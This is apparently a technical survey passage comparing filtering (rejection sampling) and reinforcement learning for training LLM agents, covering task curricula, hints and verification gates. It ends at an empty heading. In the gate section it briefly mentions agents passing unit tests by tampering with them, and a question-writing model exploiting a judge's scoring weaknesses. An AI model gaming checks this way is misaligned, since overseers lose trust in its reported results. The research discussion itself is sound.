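The cleanest comparisons come from tasks with a single written answer, where filtering looked at least as good as reinforcement learning in early 2024. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on school mathematics in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. Two rounds of filtering, with 96 samples per question, gave accuracies of 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 53% for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 44% and 51% for PPO with the same sparse reward. The two methods needed similar numbers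 of samples.

Havrilla and colleagues gave two reasons why filtering and reinforcement learning performed similarly. First, neither method explored much beyond solutions the starting model could already produce. Second, nothing unpredictable happens while a model writes out a solution, and imitating successes works well in such settings. An agent on a live website can't rely on that predictability, because an action that worked once may fail the next time.

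*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on harder mathematics. Its filtering method, RAFT, sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems, trained on the correct ones and repeated. RAFT++ adds two corrections for the model changing while it trains on a batch. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and it stops raising the token's probability once that ratio leaves a set range. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

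| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but slowed down after about 100 iterations and then fell behind. However, RAFT++ draws new samples at every iteration, whereas an agent loop that runs for only two rounds trains on much older data, so the loop may perform worse than these results suggest.

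*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), a more recent comparison, found a larger gap. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B on a synthetic counting task, using the same problems and checker for both methods. To avoid understating filtering's performance, he tuned its settings over 27 runs and used an existing GRPO recipe unchanged. GRPO still scored 8.4 points higher on easy problems and 9.2 points higher on a mixture of difficulties. Its lead was 10.9 points on problems that the starting model sometimes solved, so avoiding problems the model never solved cannot alone explain that lead. The study covers one type of task and one model, with three runs per condition.

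According to *CodeScout* (2026), the developers of several software agents, including SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, fine-tuned on a stronger model's successes, while the developers of DeepSWE and SkyRL used reinforcement learning directly. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) compares agents trained with and without a teacher. Those trained with a teacher resolved between 20.6% and 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues, and those trained by reinforcement learning without one resolved between 21.6% and 42.2%. The agents had different starting models, so the overlap is weak evidence about either method.

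### What failed attempts contribute

Leaving out failures does not change the average direction of the first update, so the benefit of including them comes from the limited number of samples and from what happens later in training.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success scores +2.6 and each failure scores −0.4. If seven succeed, each success scores +0.4 and the single failure scores −2.6, so that failure counts as much as all the successes together. Filtering would train on the seven successes at full weight and ignore the failure. If all eight succeed, GRPO makes no update, but filtering still does.

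Repeating such updates many times probably makes the policy less varied. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and that progress slowed once entropy was low. They attribute the slowdown to the model being less likely to try different lines of reasoning. When they allowed RAFT++ to make larger increases in a token's probability, entropy fell less and later results improved.

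Failures can also teach an agent to leave a bad situation. Developers sometimes discard attempts that exceed the model's context limit because their scores seem unreliable. Golubev and colleagues warn that the agent is often stuck repeating itself in these attempts. If they are discarded, training never penalises the repetition, which can then become more common. Filtering discards every such attempt, so although it can still favour behaviour that avoids loops, it gives the agent little practice at escaping them.

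Using failures carelessly can be worse than ignoring them. In Xiong and colleagues' study, plain Reinforce did worse than simple filtering on the smaller Llama model. It gave each correct answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, so when every answer to a problem was wrong, it made all of them less likely without indicating what would be better. Removing those problems improved Reinforce more than any other single change, whereas dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. GRPO ignores these problems automatically, which Xiong and colleagues consider its main advantage over plain Reinforce.

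### When attempts are slow or expensive

The resources each method needs can decide the choice between filtering and reinforcement learning before accuracy does. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, trained agents to explore a website and write a guide to it before receiving any task. The reward for a guide was how much it raised an agent's success rate on questions about the site.

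They rejected GRPO because it would have taken too much compute. The teacher's attempts averaged 375 steps of about 3,300 tokens each, or 1.2 million tokens per attempt, compared with about 13,000 in the CANOPY experiment. CANOPY's main run needed 259,200 attempts and 2,690 GPU-hours, and the same number of website explorations would process roughly 90 times as many tokens. Scoring was also slow because, with 600 training questions across 20 websites, evaluating one guide meant running another agent on about 30 questions.

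Zhang and colleagues instead generated several guides per website, kept the best and fine-tuned on the attempts that produced them. On the WebWalker benchmark, imitating a teacher raised the success rate of a Qwen3-30B agent from 22.0% to 38.2%, and two rounds of filtering raised it to 40.9%. Filtering added more for Seed-OSS-36B, raising its success rate from 28.6% to 37.5%. The second round generally added little. They never ran GRPO, so their results show that filtering was practical and useful, but not that it was better than GRPO.

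Filtering is faster here because it separates sampling from training. Developers can collect attempts over several days, on whatever machines are free, and score them before training begins. With GRPO, training repeatedly has to wait for new attempts to be collected and scored. A single attempt could take up to 12 hours, so 100 updates that each waited for the slowest attempt could take 50 days.

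Reinforcement learning can also fail in more ways. Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generated their agent's attempts, and the new version silently excluded unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first, then deteriorated after 5 to 10 iterations. The training method assumes that attempts come from the policy, but these came from a truncated version of it. Performance recovered once they restored the original sampling. Supervised fine-tuning does not depend on the probabilities with which tokens were sampled, so it is less exposed to such errors.

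### Which to use, and in what order

Filtering suits projects where attempts take hours, the reward is slow to compute or the developers cannot keep a continuous sampling system running reliably. It also makes sense when the agent mostly fails for simple reasons, such as badly formatted commands, because a few thousand good examples can correct those. Reinforcement learning is more attractive when attempts take little time and compute, an automatic check is reliable and the agent already succeeds often enough to produce groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. The case for it is stronger still when filtering has stopped helping or the agent has persistent bad habits, such as looping.

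Many developers use both, starting with filtering. Golubev and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B ten times on each of 7,249 software tasks and kept the 6,548 successful attempts, about 9% of the total. They trained on these once, leaving out steps that had caused formatting errors. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.4% to 20.5%, mainly because the agent became better at issuing valid commands. More than 100 iterations of a GRPO variant then raised it to 35.7%, and further training with a longer context raised it to 39.0%. Reinforcement learning added about twice as many points as filtering but used far more attempts.

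A warm-up on filtered trajectories matters most where GRPO alone would find few successes. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* reports a score of 63.6 with this warm-up on the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks where GRPO alone scored 7.0. CANOPY worked without a warm-up, but its starting model could already complete more than a fifth of the test tasks.

Filtering can also come between two stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes using a model trained by reinforcement learning to generate about a million filtered examples, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them, and then starting a second stage of reinforcement learning. When filtering comes first, it is probably best to keep it short, because many rounds of training only on successes would reduce the variety of attempts that GRPO needs.

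## Getting successes on hard tasks and ordering tasks by difficulty

If the agent never completes a task, a filtering loop gets no training data from it, and GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures. Developers can make more attempts, train the agent on someone else's successes first, give it hints, let it retry from a saved state, or give it an easier version of the task. These methods require different amounts of resources, and some produce trajectories that the agent would be very unlikely to produce unaided.

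### How many attempts a hard task needs

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success, which is all that rejection sampling needs, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

GRPO also needs at least one failure. The chance that a group contains both outcomes is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Pass rate p | At least one success, 8 attempts | At least one success, 32 attempts | Both outcomes, 8 attempts | Both outcomes, 32 attempts |
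|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 57% | 97% |
| 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 8% | 28% |

The two formulas give almost the same answer on hard tasks but differ on easy ones, where GRPO runs out of failures to learn from and a filtering loop keeps collecting successes from which the agent learns very little.

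Developers can also start from the chance of success they want, τ, and solve for the number of attempts:

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

An 80% chance of at least one success requires 32 attempts on a task with a 5% pass rate, 161 at 1%, and 1,609 at 0.1%. Pu and colleagues suggest estimating the pass rate of the hardest tasks in a pilot run with the starting model, then using this calculation to choose the group size. They treat the result as a minimum because the pilot is small and the calculation assumes independent attempts.

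A short pilot cannot distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. At a 1% pass rate, there is an 82% chance that all 20 pilot attempts fail. The average pass rate over a group of tasks can also mislead. Suppose the average is 5% because the agent passes a tenth of the tasks half the time and never passes the rest. With 32 attempts per task, it will find a success on about 10% of the tasks, far below the 81% that the formula gives if every task has a 5% pass rate. More attempts would hardly help, since the remaining tasks need a different remedy.

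### The pull towards easy tasks

If an agent makes 32 attempts at each task, a task with a 90% pass rate yields about 29 successful trajectories for the training data, and a task with a 5% pass rate yields fewer than 2. Fine-tuning then mostly trains the agent on what it can already do. If the agent improves only on the easier task, the next round's data will be even more lopsided.

*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect on mathematics problems with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paper uses "tail narrowing" to mean the gradual disappearance of solutions to difficult problems from the training data. The models' own correct solutions covered fewer hard problems than the original human-written ones and tended to be shorter. The models stopped improving after the third round. With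 only one or two samples per problem, three of them ended up worse than after fine-tuning on the human solutions alone.

To test whether the missing hard problems were responsible, Ding and colleagues added a worked solution for every problem a model had failed to solve. This improved results at every number of samples they tried. It also added more human-written material to the training data, so the gain may not come entirely from a better balance of difficulty.

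The simplest correction is to cap the number of trajectories per task. With a cap of four, the easy task in the example contributes 4 trajectories and the hard one still averages about 1.6, which cuts the imbalance from 18 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. A cap can also save attempts. If the agent stops after its fourth success, it needs four or five attempts at the easy task. Using the other 60 or so on the hard task raises the chance of at least one success there from 81% to about 95%.

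Reweighting makes each trajectory from a hard task count for more without changing the number of trajectories. It cannot help a task with no successes, and it is risky when a task has only one. If that trajectory counts as much as 29 others combined, the extra weight also applies to its accidental details, including any lucky guesses.

The same danger arises when developers reuse rare successes many times. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) added a store of past successes to GRPO training. When training replayed the few available successes from the start, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's entropy collapsed and it stopped exploring. The method therefore increased the weight on replayed successes gradually and gave a temporary reward for using tools early in training. Compared with plain GRPO, the full method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8% to 88.9%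 on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 77.5% on WebShop. Those figures include the effects of several changes besides the gradual schedule.

Extra attempts at hard tasks add new successes, but these take more and more attempts to find. Ding and colleagues first made eight attempts at every problem, then made more attempts at those the model solved less than half the time. For Llama 3 8B, allowing up to 64 extra attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 68.6% to 86.4%. Allowing up to 128 raised it only to 88.7%, used about 50% more samples and slightly lowered the final accuracy.

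### Demonstrations and hints

Training on demonstrations can make later attempts succeed far more often. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 165 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites such as a forum, a shop and a map. The model completed 4.8% of the tasks at first and 20.6% after fine-tuning on about a thousand demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. Ablations in *WebAgent-R1* (2025), also on WebArena, suggest that demonstrations before reinforcement learning are crucial. *OpenWebRL* (2026) gives the usual reason for this warm-up, which is that small general-purpose models often lack the knowledge needed to use live websites. It therefore fine-tunes its model on a small set of trajectories from a stronger open model before starting GRPO.

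Hints give the agent help on a particular task while leaving it to produce the trajectory. Ding and colleagues compared four kinds:

- the correct answer
- a complete worked solution
- comments on a failed attempt from a stronger model, Llama 3 70B
- the opening steps of a worked solution, with more steps revealed after each failure

They allowed up to eight hinted attempts per problem and trained the model on the solutions with the hints removed. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on three tests similar to the training data. Fine-tuning on human solutions alone gave an average of 37.3% on these tests.

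| Method | Samples in total | Problems solved at least once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, 8 attempts | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64 extra attempts on hard problems | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128 extra attempts on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Answer as hint | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Worked solution as hint | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Comments from a stronger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
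| Opening steps of a solution | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

All four hints worked better than extra attempts, with a fraction of the compute. The model solved the fewest problems when the hint was the opening steps of a solution, but this hint led to the highest accuracy after training, both for this model and for two of the other three. One likely reason is that opening steps leave more of the work to the model. When it saw a complete solution, it tended to skip steps, and it then trained on reasoning with gaps.

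Hints carry an additional risk for agents, because an agent often has to find information before it can use it. Suppose the task is to find a potato, and developers tell the agent that it is in the fridge. The agent will go straight there and succeed. Training on that trajectory with the hint removed teaches the agent to go to the fridge without any reason to expect a potato there. A hint is safer if the agent could have worked it out from what it had already seen.

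### Retrying from a saved state

Restarting a long task after one mistake throws away all the correct work before it. Suppose a task has two halves, and the agent gets each half right 20% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 4% of the time, so ten attempts give a 34% chance of at least one success. If developers can save the state after a correct first half, the same amount of work allows 20 half-attempts, and the agent has a 93% chance of getting the two successes it needs, one for each half. This assumes that a person or program can tell when the first half is correct.

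*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses saved states to collect trajectories for an agent that operates desktop software. The system saves snapshots of the virtual computer at stable points. When an attempt fails the final check, a second model, usually a stronger one, looks for the earliest step where the attempt went wrong and describes the problem without giving the solution. The system then restores the last good snapshot before that step, and the agent continues from there with the description as a hint. Only the most efficient successful branch is kept, and the failed endings are discarded.

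The researchers compared this with restarting from the beginning, using the same retry budget. A task's difficulty depends on how many basic operations it combines and how many applications it involves.

| Operations | Applications | Success with full restarts | Success with snapshots and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 74.0% | 95.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 31.5% | 83.7% |
| 40 | 3 | 14.6% | 49.8% |
| 40 | 5 | 0.4% | 24.4% |
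| 50 | 8 | 0.0% | 18.7% |

These success rates come from data collection, when the agent had help, so they do not measure how well the trained model performs alone. Only the snapshot condition included feedback, so the comparison also does not isolate the effect of saved states. Even so, the gains on the longest tasks are large. With full restarts, those tasks would have been almost absent from the training data.

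Snapshots work only if developers can restore the environment exactly. Restoring a virtual computer is practical, but Qi and colleagues note that returning to an earlier state is difficult on web pages. On a live service, restoring the agent's browser does not unsend an email or cancel an order.

### Building easier and harder versions

An easier version of a task lets the agent practise part of it. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) generated easier versions of web tasks automatically. GPT-4o listed the facts that a correct result must contain and divided them into groups, and the number of facts measured the task's difficulty. One task is to find an upcoming concert by a winner of the Chopin piano competition. It has nine facts: two about eligibility, three about the pianist and four about the concert. Keeping only one or two of the groups gives five easier tasks, with three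 to seven facts each. The rules exclude the eligibility group on its own because two facts would make the task too trivial.

Completing a smaller task differs from earning partial credit because the agent has done everything the instruction asked, so the gate can still admit only complete successes. With partial credit on the original task, the gate could admit an attempt that found the pianist but reported the wrong concert.

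Yu and colleagues instead built large tasks from small operations. They extracted tasks from software tutorial videos and broke them into reusable operations, each with the conditions it needs at the start and a way to check the result. To create a new task, a model combines compatible operations, writes a single instruction and merges the individual checks into one. Developers set the difficulty by choosing the number of operations and applications, so they can generate tasks slightly beyond what the agent can do, provided the merged checks are correct.

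### Ordering tasks by length or success rate

A curriculum uses these differences in difficulty to decide which tasks the agent attempts and when. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classes curriculum learning as a form of exploration, alongside randomness in sampling and tree search. This makes sense because the order of tasks affects which successes the agent can find.

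The simplest curriculum goes from short trajectories to long ones. In the second stage of BPO, GPT-4o outlined new tasks that differed from the earlier data in structure, length and goal, including their observations, short plans and actions, and then filled in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained the agent on the shorter examples first and gradually added longer ones, to avoid the instability they expected from mixing simple and complex tasks.

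The average success rate rose from 80.6% to 85.2%. But this stage introduced new data and a new order together, so the result does not show that the order helped. Testing that would require a comparison with training on the same examples in random order. There is also some reason to doubt how well the stage prepared the agent for unfamiliar situations, which was its purpose. On ALFWorld, it added 9.2 points on familiar tasks and only 1.5 on unfamiliar ones.

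Task length is easy to measure but only a rough guide to difficulty. In Bai and colleagues' data, easy tasks took 7.8 steps on average and hard ones 11.9. A long task may consist of routine steps, while a short one may depend on a single difficult choice. Length also doesn't reflect what the agent has already learned.

A curriculum can be based on the agent's current success rate. After each round, developers estimate the pass rate of every task from the latest attempts. They then focus on tasks the agent solves sometimes, make fewer attempts at tasks it almost always solves, and add harder tasks as its pass rates rise. For GRPO, the best tasks have a pass rate near 50%, because almost every group then contains both successes and failures. A filtering loop can still use easier tasks, but they waste attempts.

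Qi and colleagues tested a related idea on individual steps from past successes. They grouped the steps by the average probability that the current policy gave to the tokens in the action. In a single phase of training, the agent reached a success rate of 31.5% with steps in the 50–95% range, 27.9% with higher-probability steps, 23.0% with lower-probability steps and 29.1% with all the steps. With 165 test tasks, the difference between 31.5% and 29.1% is only four tasks, so the evidence for using only the middle range is weak, though the evidence against using only the lower-probability steps is stronger.

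### New tasks from failed ones

Choosing tasks by success rate works only if there are enough tasks to choose from. WebRL creates new ones from the agent's failures. After the initial fine-tuning on demonstrations, each phase runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes new instructions, using tasks the agent has failed as examples.
2. A critic, a network that predicts how likely the agent is to succeed, scores each instruction from the starting page. The system keeps those with scores between 0.05 and 0.75.
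3. GPT-4o removes tasks that are impossible on these websites, and the process continues until there are 500 tasks.
4. The agent attempts them, and a trained judge decides which attempts succeeded.
5. The agent and the critic train on the new attempts, along with selected steps from earlier successes.
6. The failures go into the pool of examples for the next phase.

Some of the new tasks are easier variants of the failed ones. In one case, the new instruction specified that a sales report should use yearly intervals, which removed an ambiguity and allowed the agent to succeed. Other new tasks are harder or combine more requirements.

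After eight phases, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 42.4% of the test tasks, up from 4.8%. About two fifths of that improvement had already come from the demonstrations. WebRL also differs from a filtering loop because it learns from failures and limits how far the policy moves in each phase. The most relevant test is therefore the version that kept using the tasks from the first phase. It improved more slowly and finished only slightly ahead of DigiRL, a reinforcement learning method that uses a fixed set of tasks and scored 30.3%. Giving DigiRL the changing tasks also improved it considerably. Together, these results are good evidence that the new tasks helped.

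The comparison with filtering, which scored 23.0%, is less informative because Qi and colleagues gave filtering only the attempts from WebRL's first phase, while WebRL collected new attempts in all eight. A fair test would have run the filtering loop for eight phases on the same changing tasks.

### Starting near the goal and moving back

A different curriculum keeps the task the same and changes where the agent starts. Suppose an agent chooses correctly 80% of the time at each step and cannot recover from mistakes. It completes a 20-step task in about 1% of attempts, but if it starts four steps from the end, it succeeds 41% of the time. Once it can finish reliably from there, developers can move the starting point earlier in the task.

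*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this method that requires one successful reference trajectory for each training task. The agent starts near the end of that trajectory and practises until its success rate reaches a set threshold. The starting point then moves back by a fixed number of steps, and the process repeats until the agent can solve most tasks from the beginning. In a second stage, the agent always starts at the beginning and explores increasingly long opening sequences of its own actions, so it also learns to finish from states that are not in the reference trajectory.

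The method also assigns credit separately to the opening and the ending of each attempt. It samples several endings from the point where the opening stops and credits the opening according to how many of them succeed. It credits each ending by comparing it with the others from the same point. This gives the agent feedback on its early actions without waiting for an entire attempt to succeed by chance.

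| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, CRPS | 83.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Du and colleagues | 96.1% | 82.6% |

CRPS, an earlier method that also moves the start back along a successful trajectory, gained 10 points over GRPO on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. The new method's larger gains probably come largely from its second stage and its way of assigning credit. Du and colleagues took the GRPO and CRPS results from other papers, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. They also report variation only between evaluations of a single trained model, not between training runs.

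The method needs a reference trajectory, so for a task that nobody has solved, developers must first obtain a success by some other means. One success is then enough to create a series of easier starting points, which makes better use of it than adding it to the training data as a single example.

### Tasks the model proposes itself

A model can also write its own tasks, which removes the limit on their number but makes checking the answers less reliable. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write questions, answer them with a search tool, and judge the answers. As judge, the model first checks each proposed question and reference answer several times, and the system discards pairs with a low average score. The model then attempts each remaining question several times.

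The question writer's reward is the entropy of the resulting scores, so it favours questions with a pass rate near 50%. With eight attempts, the reward is 1 bit if half succeed, 0.54 bits if one succeeds and zero if they all have the same result. After training the agent, the system labels questions it answered correctly more than half the time "harder" and the others "easier". The writer uses these labels to make the questions harder or easier in the next round.

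In preliminary tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose as the number of generated tasks grew from 1,000 to 10,000 to 46,000. The full system improved from round to round, while Search-R1, a reinforcement learning method that uses rule-based rewards, improved quickly at first and then got worse. But when Sun and colleagues stopped training the judge, the question writer found weaknesses in its scoring, and the agent's progress stalled. The entropy reward is the same whether the agent answers a question correctly half the time or the judge scores it inconsistently, so a question can look moderately difficult for either reason.

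Checks that run as code avoid this problem. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) builds copies of websites and generates tasks with their own checking programs. After each attempt, the program examines the site's database to see whether the task was done. The paper fine-tunes on the successful attempts and adds new tasks in later rounds. The same result always gets the same score, although a generated program can still check for the wrong thing.

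### Keeping hard tasks in the mixture

Pu and colleagues argue against the common practice of dropping tasks that the agent rarely solves. They attribute the earlier finding that hard AppWorld tasks were harmful to the use of small groups. They also argue that hard tasks become more valuable as training proceeds, because once the agent has mastered the easy tasks, only the hard ones still give GRPO something to learn from. This fits the six-point loss in their ablation when they left out the hardest tasks.

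Bai and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on its own successes, using a pool of nearly 300,000 tasks, and tested it on 1,167 tasks from unseen websites. Before this training, the model completed 26.2% of the test tasks.

| Training mixture | Ratio of easy, medium and hard tasks | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted towards hard tasks | 2 : 5 : 3 | 34.5% |
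| Easy tasks only | 1 : 0 : 0 | 36.9% |
| Drawn evenly from the whole set | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 38.2% |

Training mostly on medium and hard tasks gave the worst result of the three mixtures, and performance began to fall after about 36,000 trajectories. Bai and colleagues attribute this to repetition. About 80% of the tasks were easy, so favouring the others meant reusing a much smaller set of tasks and websites. The scores of the other two mixtures differ by only about 15 test tasks, too few to show that the harder tasks helped.

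The two studies are easier to reconcile if the number of different tasks matters as much as their difficulty. Pu and colleagues had only 90 training tasks, so dropping the hardest ones made a small set smaller. Bai and colleagues had plenty of tasks, but giving more weight to the hard ones reduced the variety. Both results support keeping hard tasks but not repeating a few of them too often. Removing impossible tasks saves attempts, but telling them apart from tasks the agent has not yet learned to solve usually takes a person or a stronger model.

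### How a curriculum can narrow training

Any rule for choosing tasks also determines which tasks the agent won't practise. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from their hard-weighted mixture, the best success rate fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. About 150,000 tasks remained, far more than the agent attempted, so repeating tasks does not explain the drop. A curriculum that keeps choosing tasks from the sites where the agent is improving could unintentionally exclude other sites and have the same effect.

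Something similar may have happened in WebRL, where the agent's success rate on the map site rose at first and then fell in later phases. Qi and colleagues suspect that the curriculum had moved towards the shop and its administration pages. Keeping old successes in the training data helps prevent such losses. Without them, the agent got worse over time. The full method allows up to twice as much old data as new.

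Difficulty limits can exclude tasks for longer than developers intend. WebRL rejects any new instruction if its critic predicts a success rate below 5%, so a wrong prediction can remove a useful task before the agent has tried it. Curricula that start near the goal have a different bias because their first stage teaches the agent to follow one successful route. A model that writes its own tasks may never write one where the right response is to refuse or ask for permission.

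Developers can limit these effects by drawing a fixed share of each round's tasks at random from the full set and by recording pass rates separately for each site or type of task. They should also retry excluded tasks every few rounds, since training on other tasks may have made some of them solvable.

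## Deciding which attempts and which steps to keep

Every method of finding successes on hard tasks relies on the gate to identify them. A gate makes false acceptances, which put failed attempts into the training data, and false rejections, which discard successful ones.

### What each kind of gate can miss

A state check inspects the environment after an attempt, for example to see whether a hot potato is on the countertop. It seldom accepts a failure but often rejects a success that the check's author did not foresee. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) lists examples from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. One agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the checking script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg". Another added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C. A manual audit of every attempt the scripts had passed found no false acceptances.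 Among the attempts the scripts had failed, one annotator found 37 false rejections and another found 35, with 34 in common.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*). They judged that 10.7% had succeeded and another 4.7% involved broken tasks. WebArena's checks had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 attempts, while WorkArena's checks, which inspect records in business software, had wrongly rejected none of 24.

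These percentages understate the loss of good data. Suppose a gate passes 30 of 100 attempts, all of them real successes, and 10.7% of the 70 it rejects are also successes. The agent then succeeded about 37 times, and the gate discarded a fifth of those successes. These rejections also bias the kept data toward the route the checker's author had in mind. If a script always rejects solutions that use shell commands, the agent learns to stop using them.

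State checks can also miss side effects. A script that checks for the right item in a shopping cart may fail to detect an unwanted item beside it.

Software agents' work is usually checked with unit tests, small programs that test whether the changed code behaves as expected. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a patch can pass and still break something else. An agent can also pass after reading the same file 20 times, or by tampering with the tests, a form of reward exploitation.

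For phone agents, Lin, Liu and colleagues (*UI-Voyager*, 2026) used rules that read each app's state through Android's debugging tool. Such rules are precise, but someone has to write them for each task, and they need access to the app's data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*MAI-UI Technical Report*, 2025) got that access by hosting open-source apps themselves. Where rules took too much work to write, they used a model as judge. Together, the rules and the model judge agreed with human annotators 83% of the time.

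A model judge reads the instruction, the actions and the screenshots, then decides whether the agent succeeded. It can judge almost any task, but it may miss a detail in a long attempt or accept the agent's claim of success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared their Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, using human labels for 140 attempts at web tasks.

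| Judge | Underlying model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

Running the two earlier judges on a stronger model made them much stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier did better mainly because of its design. It breaks each task into separate criteria and picks the most relevant screenshots for each one, instead of reading all of them at once. On a second set of 106 attempts, it accepted 8% of failures. This figure is probably more reliable than the one from the first set, because Rosset and colleagues had developed the verifier on that set.

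Rules are not always more accurate than judges. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains more than 1,300 web attempts with expert labels. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that 84% of the attempts in this collection that rule-based checks accepted were real successes, but the checks found only 56% of all the successes. The corresponding figures for a judge based on o4-mini were 82% and 48%.

### Choosing a threshold for partial scores

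WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial scores, so developers must decide how high an attempt has to score to be kept. The safest choice is to keep only attempts with full scores.

A lower threshold is stricter for some tasks than for others. In WebShop, if the product type is right, a threshold of 0.75 allows no mistakes on a request with three requirements, one on a request with four and two on a request with eight. An agent trained on these attempts may learn to ignore part of a long request.

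ScienceWorld awards points for sub-goals, so a score of 75 out of 100 may mean the agent did most of an experiment but never finished it. Keeping the whole attempt would also train the agent on the failed ending. If developers need such attempts, they can cut each one off after the last sub-goal the agent reached.

Partial successes are most useful at the start, when full successes are very rare. Developers can gradually raise the score threshold for keeping an attempt, as Gulcehre and colleagues did for translation, and drop a task's partial successes once the agent fully succeeds at that task.

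Judges that give scores need a threshold too. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which trains agents to use desktop software, keeps attempts that its judge scores at least 0.75 out of 1. Annotators examined 480 rejected attempts and found that most were unfinished, with 406 partial successes, 49 complete failures and 25 full successes.

### Why hard tasks need the strictest gate

Suppose a gate rejects 5% of real successes and accepts 2% of failures. If half of 1,000 attempts succeed, it keeps 475 good attempts and 10 bad ones, so about 2% of the training data is bad. If only a tenth succeed, it keeps 95 good attempts and 18 bad ones, and the bad share rises to 16%. The share rises even though the gate's error rates are unchanged, because more of the attempts are failures.

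In general, if p is the true success rate, a the share of successes the gate accepts and b the share of failures it accepts, then

bad share of kept data = b(1 − p) / (a·p + b(1 − p))

| Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Bad share, p = 50% | Bad share, p = 10% | Bad share, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% | 68% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3% | 28% |
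| 32% (Universal Verifier) | 1% | 1% | 12% | 59% |
| 24% (WebVoyager, GPT-4o) | 45% | 37% | 84% | 98% |

A gate that rejects half of all successes but accepts only 0.2% of failures gives much cleaner data on hard tasks than one that rejects 5% of successes and accepts 2% of failures. It needs about twice as many attempts to collect the same number of good trajectories, but this is usually worthwhile. To keep failures at 5% of the kept data, a gate that accepts 95% of successes can accept at most 5% of failures when half of attempts succeed, 0.6% when a tenth do, and 0.05% when one in a hundred does.

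Few automatic checks are that precise. Developers can require two different checks to agree, or have a person read every attempt the gate accepts on the hardest tasks. The reading is manageable because, with a 1% success rate and the gate in the first row, only about 29 of 1,000 attempts are accepted. Without either safeguard, giving hard tasks more weight in training also gives more weight to their bad data.

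False acceptances also distort difficulty estimates. If a gate accepts 2% of failures, a task the agent has never solved will appear to have a 2% pass rate.

### Auditing the gate

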